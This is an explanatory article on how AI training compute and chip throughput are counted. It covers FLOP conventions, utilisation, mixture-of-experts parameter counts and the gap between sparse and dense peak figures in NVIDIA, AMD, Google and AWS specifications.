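# Sparse throughput figures and the counting of AI compute

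## What peak throughput, sparsity and training compute mean

Computing power, or compute, is the usual measure of scale in artificial intelligence. Chipmakers advertise a processor by the number of arithmetic operations it could perform each second, and researchers describe a model by the number of operations used to train it. Governments have written both quantities into law. Both depend on which operations are counted, and a different counting convention can change a chip's figure by a factor of two and a model's by a factor of twenty or more.

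Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Rates are measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chips reach hundreds or thousands of teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s, or trillions of FLOP/s), and large training runs use 10^24 FLOP or more. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both the count and the rate, so a reader has to check whether a figure is per second.

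### From one multiplication to a chip's peak

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. The model multiplies a list of input numbers by a grid of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. For each output, the chip multiplies every input by the matching weight and adds the product to a running total. Each multiplication and its addition form a multiply-accumulate, which hardware performs as one instruction but which by convention counts as two operations. Multiplying a list of 1,000 inputs by a 1,000-by-1,000 grid of weights therefore takes a million multiply-accumulates, or two million FLOP. Some papers report multiply-accumulates instead of FLOP. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, says on its methods page, *Estimation*, that it converts them at two FLOP each to match the way chipmakers report performance.

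A chip's peak throughput is the product of three numbers: how many arithmetic units it has, how many operations each unit completes per tick of the clock, and how fast the clock ticks. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 528 tensor cores, units that do nothing except multiply small matrices. Each completes 512 multiply-accumulates per tick on 16-bit numbers, which makes 1,024 operations, and the clock for this work tops out at 1.83 GHz:

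528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 989 TFLOP/s

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, reach the same figure, which matches NVIDIA's published specification. They also point out a trap. Other parts of the H100 run at up to 1.98 GHz, and anyone who puts that clock into the sum gets about 1,070 TFLOP/s, a rate the tensor cores cannot reach. Nor does the name "H100" settle the matter. The version on a plug-in PCIe card has 456 tensor cores and a tensor clock of 1.62 GHz, which gives 756 TFLOP/s, as a contributor to NVIDIA's developer forum worked out in the thread *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*

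The peak assumes that every tensor core is busy on every clock cycle and that the clock stays at its maximum speed, but neither holds for long. When Pedersen and colleagues ran large 16-bit matrix multiplications continuously on an H100, its clock varied between about 1.20 and 1.56 GHz, with a mean of 1.35 GHz, because the chip slows itself to stay within its power and heat limits. At that mean speed, an H100 would deliver only about 731 TFLOP/s even if every tensor core were always busy.

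### Precision and utilisation

The figure of 989 TFLOP/s applies to BF16, a format with a precision of 16 bits per value. FP8 has 8 bits and FP4 has 4, and each halving usually doubles the peak, so the H100's FP8 peak is about 1,979 TFLOP/s. According to NVIDIA's H100 white paper, FP8 halves storage and doubles throughput compared with the 16-bit formats. Real gains are somewhat smaller than the nominal ones. On the GB200, a newer NVIDIA chip, Pedersen and colleagues compared several formats with TF32, which runs at half the BF16 rate. On large matrices, FP8 ran 3.27 times as fast as TF32, compared with four times in the specification, and NVIDIA's version of FP4 ran 6.10 times as fast, compared with eight.

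Tallies of training compute generally ignore precision. Epoch AI applies no multiplier for it, so an operation on 8-bit numbers weighs as much as one on 32-bit numbers. A developer who switches from BF16 to FP8 can thus log up to twice the compute from the same chips in the same month. (US export rules do adjust for precision when they rate chips: they multiply operations per second by bit length.)

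Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real training run achieves. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the standard formula in terms of them:

utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

The chip spends the rest of the time waiting for memory, other chips or software. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA consider 35–50% healthy, but they found an average of about 20% over two weeks in a group of the company's own clusters.

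All these percentages depend on the peak used as the denominator. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,048 TFLOP/s per GB200 chip in training a large model, which is 42% of the chip's BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s but 21% of its FP8 peak. Pedersen and colleagues saw this effect in a month-long run on 6,144 GB200 chips. When the engineers switched from a mix of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic to BF16 alone, throughput barely changed, but the reported utilisation rose because they were dividing by a lower peak. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, avoid such jumps by dividing all their results by the BF16 peak, including those from 8-bit runs, and they state that they do so. This makes their percentages comparable with one another, but the percentages no longer show how much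 of the FP8 hardware the 8-bit runs used.

### Total and active parameters

In a dense model, every token passes through every weight, so the arithmetic per token grows in proportion to the model's size. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can grow without that proportional increase. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer of a dense model contains one large feed-forward network that processes every token. An MoE model puts many such networks, called experts, side by side, and a small learned router picks a few of them to process each token.

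Tao and colleagues give the example of a layer with 128 experts in which each token visits 4. The token uses 3.125% of the experts, but a larger share of the model, because some parts serve every token: the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to each other, and the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. With N experts, of which each token visits K:

total parameters = always-used parameters + N × parameters per expert

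active parameters = always-used parameters + K × parameters per expert

The gap between total and active parameters has widened quickly. In the survey by Tao and colleagues, Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023, activates 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters, or 28%. Kimi K3, from 2026, activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, or under 4%. These ratios are approximate because developers disagree on whether to count parts such as the output layer or the components that handle images.

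Total parameters still matter because the chips must store and update every weight. Each token uses only some of the experts, which reduces the arithmetic, but different tokens use different experts, so a training run eventually uses all of them.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers often do not publish the number of operations they used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from the model's size and training data, or from the hardware used.

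The estimate of training compute from model size and data goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which put training at about six operations per parameter per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the six from a single weight matrix W with P rows and M columns. The matrix X holds the inputs for D tokens.

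In the forward pass, the model computes Y = XW, which takes D × P × M multiply-accumulates, or 2DPM operations. W has P × M weights, so this is two operations per weight per token.

In the backward pass the training program works out how to change the weights so as to reduce the loss L, the measure of the model's error. This needs two more products of the same size:

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ (∂L/∂Y)

∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y) Wᵀ

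The first gives the correction to the weights. The second carries the error signal back to the previous layer, which needs it to compute corrections of its own. Each costs 2DPM operations, so the backward pass adds four operations per weight per token to the forward pass's two. Summed over all the matrices in the model:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula leaves out the arithmetic attention does to compare tokens directly with one another, because those comparisons involve no weights. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this arithmetic to the rest as the length of the training passages, in tokens, divided by eight times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token). A model of width 8,192 that trains on passages of 8,192 tokens therefore does an eighth more arithmetic than the formula gives, which is a tolerable error for most purposes.

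For an MoE model the parameters in the formula are the active ones, because a weight that a token never meets performs no operations on it. Both Epoch AI and the Megatron Core report follow this rule. The stakes are easy to see in a recent case. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's model Beam has 501.3 billion total and 23.4 billion active parameters, and its pretraining, the first and longest phase of training on text, covered 23.8 trillion tokens. From the active parameters:

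6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using the total parameter count would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 21 times as much. The threshold in the EU's AI Act, 10^25 FLOP, lies between the two figures. Only the lower figure approximates the amount of arithmetic Reflection's chips did in pretraining.

The count can be wrong even when it follows the right rule. Pedersen and colleagues found a job on 288 chips whose reported utilisation was 54%, while the chips' own counters indicated about 26%. The MoE model compressed each token from 2,048 values to 512 before the experts processed it, but the training software counted operations as though the experts worked on all 2,048. This inflated the operation count roughly threefold, and correcting it lowered the reported utilisation to 18%.

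The hardware estimate needs no knowledge of the model at all:

C = chips × seconds × peak × utilisation

Epoch AI illustrates it with iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days (one V100-day being one of NVIDIA's V100 chips working for one day). The V100 has a 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOP/s, and Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

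At 50% utilisation the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22. That spread is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model and its data when it can. Both methods estimate the same quantity, and EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, combines them in one equation, in which achieved throughput times training time equals 6 × parameters × tokens. When both sides are known, the equation gives the utilisation.

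Applying a utilisation typical of dense models to an MoE training run will tend to overstate its compute. The Megatron Core report found that matrix multiplications take up about 70% of the running time for Llama-3 405B, a dense model, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model. Token routing and many small operations take up much of the rest of DeepSeek-V3's running time.

### Two things with the name "sparsity"

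Engineers call MoE models sparse, and they use the same word for a largely unrelated feature of NVIDIA's chips.

The H100's tensor cores can skip half the multiplications if at least two of every four consecutive weights in a matrix are zero, a pattern called 2:4 sparsity. NVIDIA describes this as doubling the performance of standard tensor-core operations, so it quotes a second peak twice as high. This sparse figure includes the multiplications by zero that the chip skips, while the dense figure, 989 TFLOP/s for the H100 at BF16, includes only the multiplications it carries out. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that setting weights to zero does not make the multiplication smaller if the matrix stays in its ordinary dense form.

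An MoE model is sparse because it uses only some of its experts for each token. The software groups the tokens by expert, and each expert then processes its group in an ordinary dense multiplication. The expert's weight matrix is full of non-zero numbers, so the tensor cores have nothing to skip and run at the dense rate at best, not at the chip's sparse figure. A developer could prune each expert's weights to the 2:4 pattern to get the faster rate, but the same pruning would also speed up a dense model.

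The distinction between dense and sparse peaks matters when the hardware formula is used to estimate training compute. A thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40% of the dense BF16 peak perform about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimator who uses the sparse peak from the data sheet but keeps the 40% utilisation gets 2.1 × 10^24, whether the model is dense or MoE. The sparse peak gives the correct result only if utilisation is also measured against it, which makes the utilisation 20%.

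### Why regulators count operations

A law aimed at the most capable AI models needs a way to identify them, ideally before release. Training compute can help because it is somewhat related to ability, and a developer can calculate it in advance from the planned size of the model and its data, or from the number of chips it has booked and for how many days. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as compute grows over many orders of magnitude, by about 11% for each tenfold increase if the compute is split well between model size and data. Epoch AI finds that scores on tests of ability also rise with compute, predictably within one family of models but more loosely between families that differ in design or data. Two models on the same side of a threshold may therefore differ considerably in ability. Outsiders can only estimate a model's training compute, and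 Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction even in estimates it labels "confident".

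## Nvidia's data sheets from the A100 to Rubin

NVIDIA introduced 2:4 sparsity in 2020 with its Ampere generation, which includes the A100 data-centre chip. Since then, its AI chips have had two peak throughput figures, one dense and one sparse. NVIDIA has changed which figures it prints and what it calls them from one generation to the next.

### How a chip skips multiplications

NVIDIA described the process in a white paper on its Ampere gaming chips. Engineers first train the network with dense weights. Then they prune it by setting two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, normally the two already closest to zero. Pruning reduces accuracy somewhat, so they train the remaining weights a little longer to recover it.

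Pruning turns a group of weights such as 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7 into 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The software then stores only 0.9 and −0.7, each with a two-bit index for its place in the group (00 for the first, 11 for the fourth). At 16 bits per weight, the group shrinks from 64 bits to 36, which NVIDIA rounds to a twofold reduction.

During the multiplication, four inputs a, b, c and d, which don't need to be pruned, line up with the four weights. The tensor core reads the indices, selects a and d, and computes 0.9a − 0.7d. This takes two multiply-accumulates instead of four and gives exactly the same result as multiplying the inputs by all four weights after pruning.

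If half of a matrix's weights are zero but the zeros fall at random, about 5 groups in 16 will have fewer than two zeros, so the matrix does not fit the pattern as it stands. A matrix that is nine-tenths zeros still gains at most a factor of two, because the tensor core performs two multiplications for each group however many zeros it contains.

### A rate that includes skipped work

A user of NVIDIA's developer forum worked through what this does to the advertised peak in the thread *Dense vs Sparse Tensor Core Performance (FP16)*. The chip was an RTX 3090, a gaming card. Each of its streaming multiprocessors (the blocks into which NVIDIA divides a chip) can do 512 multiply-adds per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, according to the white paper, or 1,024 with sparsity. The user took a small product with 16 rows, 16 columns and a depth of 8:

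16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 multiply-adds

dense: 2,048 ÷ 512 = 4 cycles

pruned: 1,024 ÷ 512 = 2 cycles

The pruned product takes half the time because it contains half as many multiply-adds. The hardware still does 512 of them per cycle. Another contributor confirmed that the rating of 1,024 includes the skipped multiplications, since it is the original 2,048 divided by the 2 cycles.

A third contributor quoted measurements from an academic study that fit this account. On an A100, a dense instruction covering a depth of 16 took 24.4 cycles from start to finish, and a sparse one covering a depth of 32 took 24.3. The sparse instruction covers twice the depth in almost the same time because it skips half of it. Both times are much longer than the 4 cycles above because the chip overlaps many such instructions.

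The sparse figure is defensible as a statement about time, because on a matrix with the right pattern of zeros, the chip finishes as soon as a dense chip twice as fast would. It is wrong as a count of operations, and it doesn't show how fast the chip will run an unpruned model.

### From two numbers to one

NVIDIA's A100 data sheet clearly shows throughput with and without sparsity side by side. It lists 312 and 624 TFLOP/s for 16-bit tensor operations, with an asterisk on the larger number and the note "With sparsity". In a technical article on the same chip, NVIDIA called the larger numbers "effective" rates.

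A sheet that NVIDIA (2020) issued that August for boards carrying several A100s already omitted the dense number. It lists a four-chip board at 2.5 PFLOP/s (thousands of TFLOP/s) in FP16, which is four times the A100's sparse rate of 624 TFLOP/s. An asterisk marks the figure, but the reader has to know to halve it. The same line lists the board's 64-bit rate of 78 TFLOP/s, which is dense. Anyone comparing the two would conclude that 16-bit arithmetic runs 32 times as fast as 64-bit, when the dense ratio is 16.

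Starting with the H100, Nvidia gave the sparse figure top billing. In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) call this the first rule of "Jensen math", their name for how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, counts performance. Under this rule, a chip that does 989.4 dense TFLOP/s in FP16 is listed at 1,979.81. The sparse figure is especially easy to misread because it is also the H100's dense FP8 peak. Without a label, it could mean 16-bit arithmetic with half the work skipped or 8-bit arithmetic with all of it done.

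The next generation, Blackwell, supports FP4. Its GB200 has a dense FP4 peak of 10 PFLOP/s, and sparsity doubles this to 20. Up to this point, halving a sparse figure gave the dense one, but this doesn't work for Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 revision. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that NVIDIA raised dense FP4 throughput by half and left the sparse figure unchanged. NVIDIA quotes a dense FP4 peak of 15 PFLOP/s for this chip, three times its FP8 rate. Halving the sparse 20 would give 10, which is a third too low.

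### "AI TOPS" and the one-petaflop desktop

For consumers, NVIDIA reduces all this to one number in "AI TOPS", or tera-operations per second. It advertises the RTX 5090, a gaming card, at 3,352 AI TOPS, a label that includes neither a number format nor the word "sparse". The card's dense rates appear in another forum thread, *Rtx 5090 Peak BF16 Tensor TFLOPS*: 419 TFLOP/s for FP16 when the chip keeps its running totals in 16 bits, and 209 for BF16 with totals in 32 bits. Three doublings lead from the larger of these rates to the advertised one:

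419 × 2 (for FP8) × 2 (for FP4) × 2 (for sparsity) = 3,352

The advertised figure is therefore 16 times the card's dense BF16 rate, and anyone converting it to the US export-control metric has to remove the sparsity speedup first.

NVIDIA advertises one petaflop for DGX Spark, a small desktop computer it sells to AI developers, built around the GB10 chip. A reply in the forum thread *1PFLOP* explains that the number assumes NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, with sparsity switched on. Many owners doubted that the machine could reach it. One of them wrote a test program and posted the results as *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*.

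The program keeps its data in the registers beside the tensor cores and issues multiplication instructions back to back, so that slow memory does not limit the chip's speed. In dense NVFP4 it measured about 511 TFLOP/s against a specification of 500. With 2:4 sparsity it measured 1,014 to 1,022 against 1,000. Five further runs on machines with the same chip, including models from ASUS, HP and Lenovo, gave sparse rates between 973 and 1,008. The results depend on packing two 4-bit numbers into each byte. Giving each number its own byte, which the poster calls the natural first thing to try, halves both rates.

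This test is the strongest support for NVIDIA's way of counting, because the hardware itself produces the doubling and anyone with suitably pruned weights can get it. But the test's figures, like NVIDIA's, include the skipped multiplications, since a sparse instruction is counted at a depth of 128 and a dense one at 64. The chip carried out about the same number of multiplications per second in both modes.

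Ordinary programs fall well short of both figures. The same owner's best dense matrix multiplication, using NVIDIA's own library, reached about 375 TFLOP/s because the machine's memory could not deliver data any faster. Chatting with a model uses far less of the chip's capacity. Another owner generated up to 120 tokens per second with a model that has 3 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 0.7 TFLOP/s, less than 0.2% of the dense peak. The half of the advertised petaflop that depends on sparsity therefore makes no difference to this owner, even if the model's weights are pruned.

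### Who meets the condition

Very few models have weights in the 2:4 pattern. Patel and colleagues write that "no one uses" it. Chu and colleagues call adoption "minimal" and blame the accuracy lost by forcing half the values to zero, a loss that is greatest in low-precision formats. Neither article includes a survey of models, so these are the judgements of well-connected analysts, not measurements. Chip designers' choices support them, though. NVIDIA used Blackwell Ultra's extra FP4 circuitry only to raise dense throughput, and AMD dropped structured sparsity from several low-precision formats on its MI355X to save silicon. NVIDIA's engineers also use dense peaks to calculate the utilisation they report for their own training runs.

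NVIDIA was more optimistic in 2020, when its white paper described "virtually no loss" of accuracy across dozens of pruned networks for vision, translation and other tasks. Both accounts may be right, because those networks predate today's large language models, and a model already compressed to 4 bits per weight has less precision left to lose. One contributor to the forum thread on the RTX 3090 also defended the sparse rating, arguing that many matrices are at least half zeros and that programmers can reorder them to fit the pattern. That is true of some workloads, but it depends on someone doing the reordering.

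The sparse rate is harder to reach in training than in deployment. NVIDIA's recipe prunes only after a complete dense training run, which cannot use the sparse rate. Even if a developer imposed the pattern from the start, the gain would be small. Training takes six operations per weight per token, and only the two in the forward pass would be sure to speed up. The two that compute corrections do not use the weights. The two that carry the error signal back use the transposed weight matrix, where the groups of four run along the other side of the grid, and pruning along one side does not guarantee the pattern along the other. Doubling the speed of the forward product alone would cut the arithmetic time from six units to five, so training would run at most 1.2 times as fast. A pattern that satisfied the rule in both directions would raise that limit to 1.5 times but would constrain the weights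 more tightly.

NVIDIA still used sparsity in its claims about training. In the same white paper, it says the A40, a data-centre card, has up to 5 times the training throughput of its predecessor, or "10X with Sparsity".

### Rubin's inference and training figures

For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA lists peak NVFP4 rates of 50 PFLOP/s for inference (running a finished model) and 35 PFLOP/s for training. In the footnotes to its current specifications, NVIDIA marks the inference figure "Sparse specification", meaning that it assumes skipped values, and the training figure "Dense specification". Inference that skips nothing therefore has a peak of 35 PFLOP/s. NVIDIA also marks the FP8 rate of 17.5 PFLOP/s and the BF16 rate of 4 PFLOP/s as dense.

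It took some time to become clear that Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s was a sparse figure. When NVIDIA previewed the chip in March 2025, Patel and colleagues took the figure to be dense. A later SemiAnalysis article called it sparse and put the dense rate at 33.3 PFLOP/s. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE reported 50 petaflops for Rubin and "up to 10" for Blackwell, without mentioning sparsity. Kyle Aubrey, a director of technical marketing at NVIDIA, published a table that also gave 50 and 10, with a footnote reading only "Transformer Engine compute". The following month, Chu and colleagues remarked that sparse FLOPs no longer appeared in NVIDIA's materials. On an NVIDIA data sheet hosted by the distributor PNY, the training, FP8 and BF16 lines have a footnote, but the inference line does not. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* later gave the headline figure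 as "50 sparse PFLOPS".

The hardware itself settles which number is dense. Chu and colleagues list 224 streaming multiprocessors, 32,768 FP4 multiply-accumulates per cycle in each, and a clock of 2.38 GHz:

224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 × 10^9 ≈ 34.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s

That accounts for the 35 PFLOP/s. The other 15 can only come from work the chip avoids.

NVIDIA calls the method adaptive compression or adaptive sparsity. On earlier chips, engineers pruned the weights in advance. Rubin can also drop values that the model produces while it runs. NVIDIA's article on the architecture uses attention as the example. The chip first computes, at the dense rate, a full table of scores for how relevant the tokens are to one another. It then compresses the table to the 2:4 form, keeping some of the scores and a record of their positions. The next step converts only the remaining scores into proportions, and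 the multiplication after that runs on the sparse path.

Because part of the work stays dense, a real job's throughput will be between the two peaks. If half of a job's FP4 arithmetic ran at 50 PFLOP/s and half at 35, the average would be about 41.

It is not yet clear whether the method reduces accuracy. In February 2026 Chu and colleagues wrote that it automatically removes zeros from the data and leaves other values unchanged, which would not affect accuracy. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's engineers described it differently later that year at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference. They said that the chip skips values *near* zero, which makes the results approximate, and that the operator has to turn the feature on with a software flag. NVIDIA showed benchmark scores close to the dense ones and said most models need no retraining.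 It also showed a pair of near-identical portraits, which ServeTheHome called a single handpicked data point. All of this evidence comes from NVIDIA. Chu and colleagues found many engineers sceptical and thought it very possible that the 50 PFLOP/s figure would prove to be "purely marketing", like the earlier sparse figures. Still, they expect the method to be used more widely than 2:4 pruning was, because nobody has to prune and retrain a model first.

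The choice of figure matters more at scale. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips as delivering 2 zettaFLOP/s (2 × 10^21) for inference. The data centre's dense peak is 1.4 zettaFLOP/s in FP4 and 0.16 zettaFLOP/s in BF16.

### How sparsity and precision multiply

Sparsity and precision are independent choices, so their effects multiply. The table lists peak throughput in TFLOP/s. For the H100 and GB200, the sparse figures are double the dense ones.

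| Chip | BF16 dense | BF16 sparse | FP8 dense | FP8 sparse | FP4 dense | FP4 sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | no FP8 | no FP8 | no FP4 | no FP4 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 3,958 | no FP4 | no FP4 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | not listed | 17,500 | not listed | 35,000 | 50,000 |

A seller can thus describe one H100 as a chip of 989, 1,979 or 3,958 TFLOP/s without stating anything false. The ratio of the largest figure in the table to the dense BF16 rate has grown with each generation, from 2 for the A100 to 4 for the H100, 8 for the GB200 and 12.5 for Rubin. From the A100 to Rubin, dense BF16 throughput rose about 13-fold, while the largest figure rose 80-fold.

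A comparison between generations overstates the gain when it counts the new chip's throughput more generously than the old one's. NVIDIA made such a comparison as soon as it had sparsity to advertise. In the 2020 white paper, it credited the RTX 3080 with 2.7 times the tensor throughput of the RTX 2080 Super. That ratio compares the RTX 3080's sparse throughput, 238 TFLOP/s, with the RTX 2080 Super's dense throughput, 89.2 TFLOP/s, as NVIDIA disclosed in the chart's caption. When both are measured dense, the RTX 3080 has 1.3 times the throughput.

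Changing the precision as well has a larger effect. Set the GB200 at sparse FP4 against the H100 at dense FP8, and the new chip looks ten times as fast. Of that factor of ten, two comes from shorter numbers and two from skipped multiplications, which leaves 2.5 for the increase in dense FP8 throughput. The step from the GB200 to Rubin allows an even wider range of claims:

| Basis of comparison | GB200 (PFLOP/s) | Rubin (PFLOP/s) | Apparent gain |
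|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, both dense | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6× |
| FP4, both sparse | 20 | 50 | 2.5× |
| FP8, both dense | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5× |
| FP4, both dense | 10 | 35 | 3.5× |
| Rubin at sparse FP4, GB200 at dense FP4 | 10 | 50 | 5× |
| Rubin at sparse FP4, GB200 at dense FP8 | 5 | 50 | 10× |

NVIDIA advertises the fivefold gain. According to Chu and colleagues, the company considers it justified to compare compressed throughput with dense throughput because adaptive compression is supposed to preserve accuracy. For training in FP8 or FP4, the fair figure is a 3.5-fold gain. The gain for BF16 training is only 1.6-fold, because NVIDIA widened the tensor cores only for the shorter formats.

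### Sparse figures in the record of GPU progress

Measuring how fast chips are improving requires keeping to one convention. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits exponential trends to the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. Its main results use dense peaks, and show FP16 throughput growing by 62.3% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, and FP32 throughput by 51.4%, doubling every 1.67 years.

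They treat sparsity as a "data-dependent feature" and plot it as a separate line that assumes the full theoretical doubling. Sparsity adds about ten percentage points to yearly growth in both formats, "if it can be utilized". They leave it out of their list of each year's best chip so that the results hold for a wider class of workloads.

Throughput grows 62% a year, or 72% if sparse figures are counted. Over five years, the first rate multiplies throughput by 11 and the second by 15. The extra growth is partly an artefact of fitting a trend line. Sparsity doubled the figures once, in 2020, but the fit treats that step as a faster yearly rate. Extending the line therefore projects further doublings that sparsity cannot supply.

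Del Sozzo and colleagues make a similar complaint about precision. "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of GPU progress, rests on a series that begins with FP16 and ends with FP4. They object that 4-bit arithmetic can do less than 16-bit arithmetic and that bit lengths cannot keep halving. They estimate that the mixed series gives a rate of progress nearly double the one they find.

They dealt with this by leaving out FP8 and FP4, reasoning that each halving of the bit length usually doubles the rate, so the FP16 trend also covers the shorter formats. They note one exception, the B300 version of Blackwell Ultra, whose FP4 rate is about 3.1 times its FP8 rate. Rubin, which came too late for their data, is a second exception. Its BF16 rate is 4 PFLOP/s, so two halvings should give 16 PFLOP/s in FP4, but its dense FP4 peak is 35 PFLOP/s.

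## Other chipmakers' figures and the exaflop totals of public supercomputers

NVIDIA's rivals also choose which operations to count. AMD and Amazon publish both dense and sparse figures, Google and Qualcomm publish only dense ones, and Cerebras advertises a sparse figure that assumes far more zeros than NVIDIA's does. Organisations announcing supercomputers then multiply one of these figures by the number of chips to get an exaflop total.

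### AMD and Google

AMD's MI355X, launched in June 2025, competes with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. AMD prints dense and sparse peaks side by side on its data sheet: 2.5 and 5.0 PFLOP/s in FP16, and 5.0 and 10.1 in FP8. The dense column is easy to check. The chip has 1,024 matrix cores, AMD's counterpart to tensor cores, and a top clock speed of 2.4 GHz. If each core does 1,024 operations per tick, as the H100's tensor cores do, the peak is:

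1,024 × 1,024 × 2.4 × 10^9 ≈ 2,517 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is AMD's dense FP16 figure.

The sheet also gives FP4 peaks of 10.1 PFLOP/s dense and 20.1 sparse, but the sparse figure is doubtful. AMD's product page lists sparse rates for the 16-bit and 8-bit formats and only a dense rate for the 6-bit and 4-bit ones. That fits SemiAnalysis's report that AMD dropped sparsity from several low-precision formats, so the sparse figure may just be the dense one doubled, without hardware support.

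AMD sometimes mixes sparse and dense figures. In a brief for buyers, it lists a server of eight MI355X chips at 40.3 PFLOP/s in BF16 with sparsity and, in the same sentence, 80.5 PFLOP/s in its 4-bit format. Per chip, that is 5.0 PFLOP/s sparse and 10.1 dense, so going from 16 bits to 4 appears to double the speed, when the dense rate actually quadruples. The launch table in Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* gives the sparse figures for FP16 and FP8 under the heading "peak theoretical", without labeling them as sparse.

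Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. The specification table in Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 2,307 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 4,614 in FP8 for the Ironwood chip, with no sparse figure. The FP8 figure is exactly twice the BF16 figure, so the change of precision accounts for all of the difference. Ironwood also has four "SparseCores", which are separate units for looking up entries in very large tables. Recommendation systems do these lookups constantly, and they are unrelated to skipped multiplications.

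The choice of precision alone can distort a comparison between generations of Google's chips. Ironwood's predecessor, Trillium, runs at 918 TFLOP/s in both FP8 and BF16, so Ironwood is 5.0 times as fast in FP8 but 2.5 times as fast in BF16.

### Four speeds for Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has published four different peaks for its Trainium2 chip, each about twice the one before. It first described clusters of up to 100,000 chips with 65 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, or 1 EFLOP/s). From these figures, AnandTech's *Amazon's Trainium2 AI Accelerator Features 96 GB of HBM, Quadruples Training Performance* calculated about 650 TFLOP/s per chip, close to the dense BF16 rate of 667 TFLOP/s that AWS later documented. AWS's launch post of December 2024, *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference*,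 gives 1.3 PFLOP/s for dense FP8 and 5.2 PFLOP/s for sparse FP8. AWS's technical documentation, *Trainium2 Architecture*, gives the same dense rate but a sparse rate of 2,563 TFLOP/s, about half the launch figure.

The ratio of sparse to dense therefore depends on the format and on which AWS page one reads:

2,563 ÷ 667 ≈ 3.8 (BF16, documentation)

2,563 ÷ 1,299 ≈ 2.0 (FP8, documentation)

5.2 ÷ 1.3 = 4.0 (FP8, launch post)

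The factor of four comes from a stricter pattern of zeros than NVIDIA's. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* advertises "4x sparsity (16:4)", which means keeping four values out of every sixteen, so three quarters must be zero. According to the documentation, the chip reaches the same sparse rate in FP8 and in the 16-bit formats. Sparsity therefore multiplies throughput by four in BF16 but only by two in FP8, where the dense rate is already double. For a single core, AWS lists dense rates of 79 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 158 in FP8, and up to 316 with sparsity in any of these formats.

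The 5.2 PFLOP/s figure most likely comes from multiplying the FP8 rate by a factor that holds only for 16-bit arithmetic. The discrepancy carries over to whole servers. The launch post lists 83.2 PFLOP/s of sparse FP8 for a server with 16 chips, while AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture* lists 41. The AWS document also includes the 83.2 figure, but as the dense FP8 rate of a machine with 64 chips.

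For Trainium3, the next generation, AWS leads with a dense figure. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 2,517 TFLOP/s in FP8, and AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* describes the hardware in enough detail to confirm that it includes no skipped work. Each of the chip's eight cores has a grid of 128 by 128 processing elements, each element does four 8-bit multiply-accumulates per tick, and the clock runs at 2.4 GHz:

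8 × 128 × 128 × 4 × 2 × 2.4 × 10^9 ≈ 2,517 × 10^12 FLOP/s

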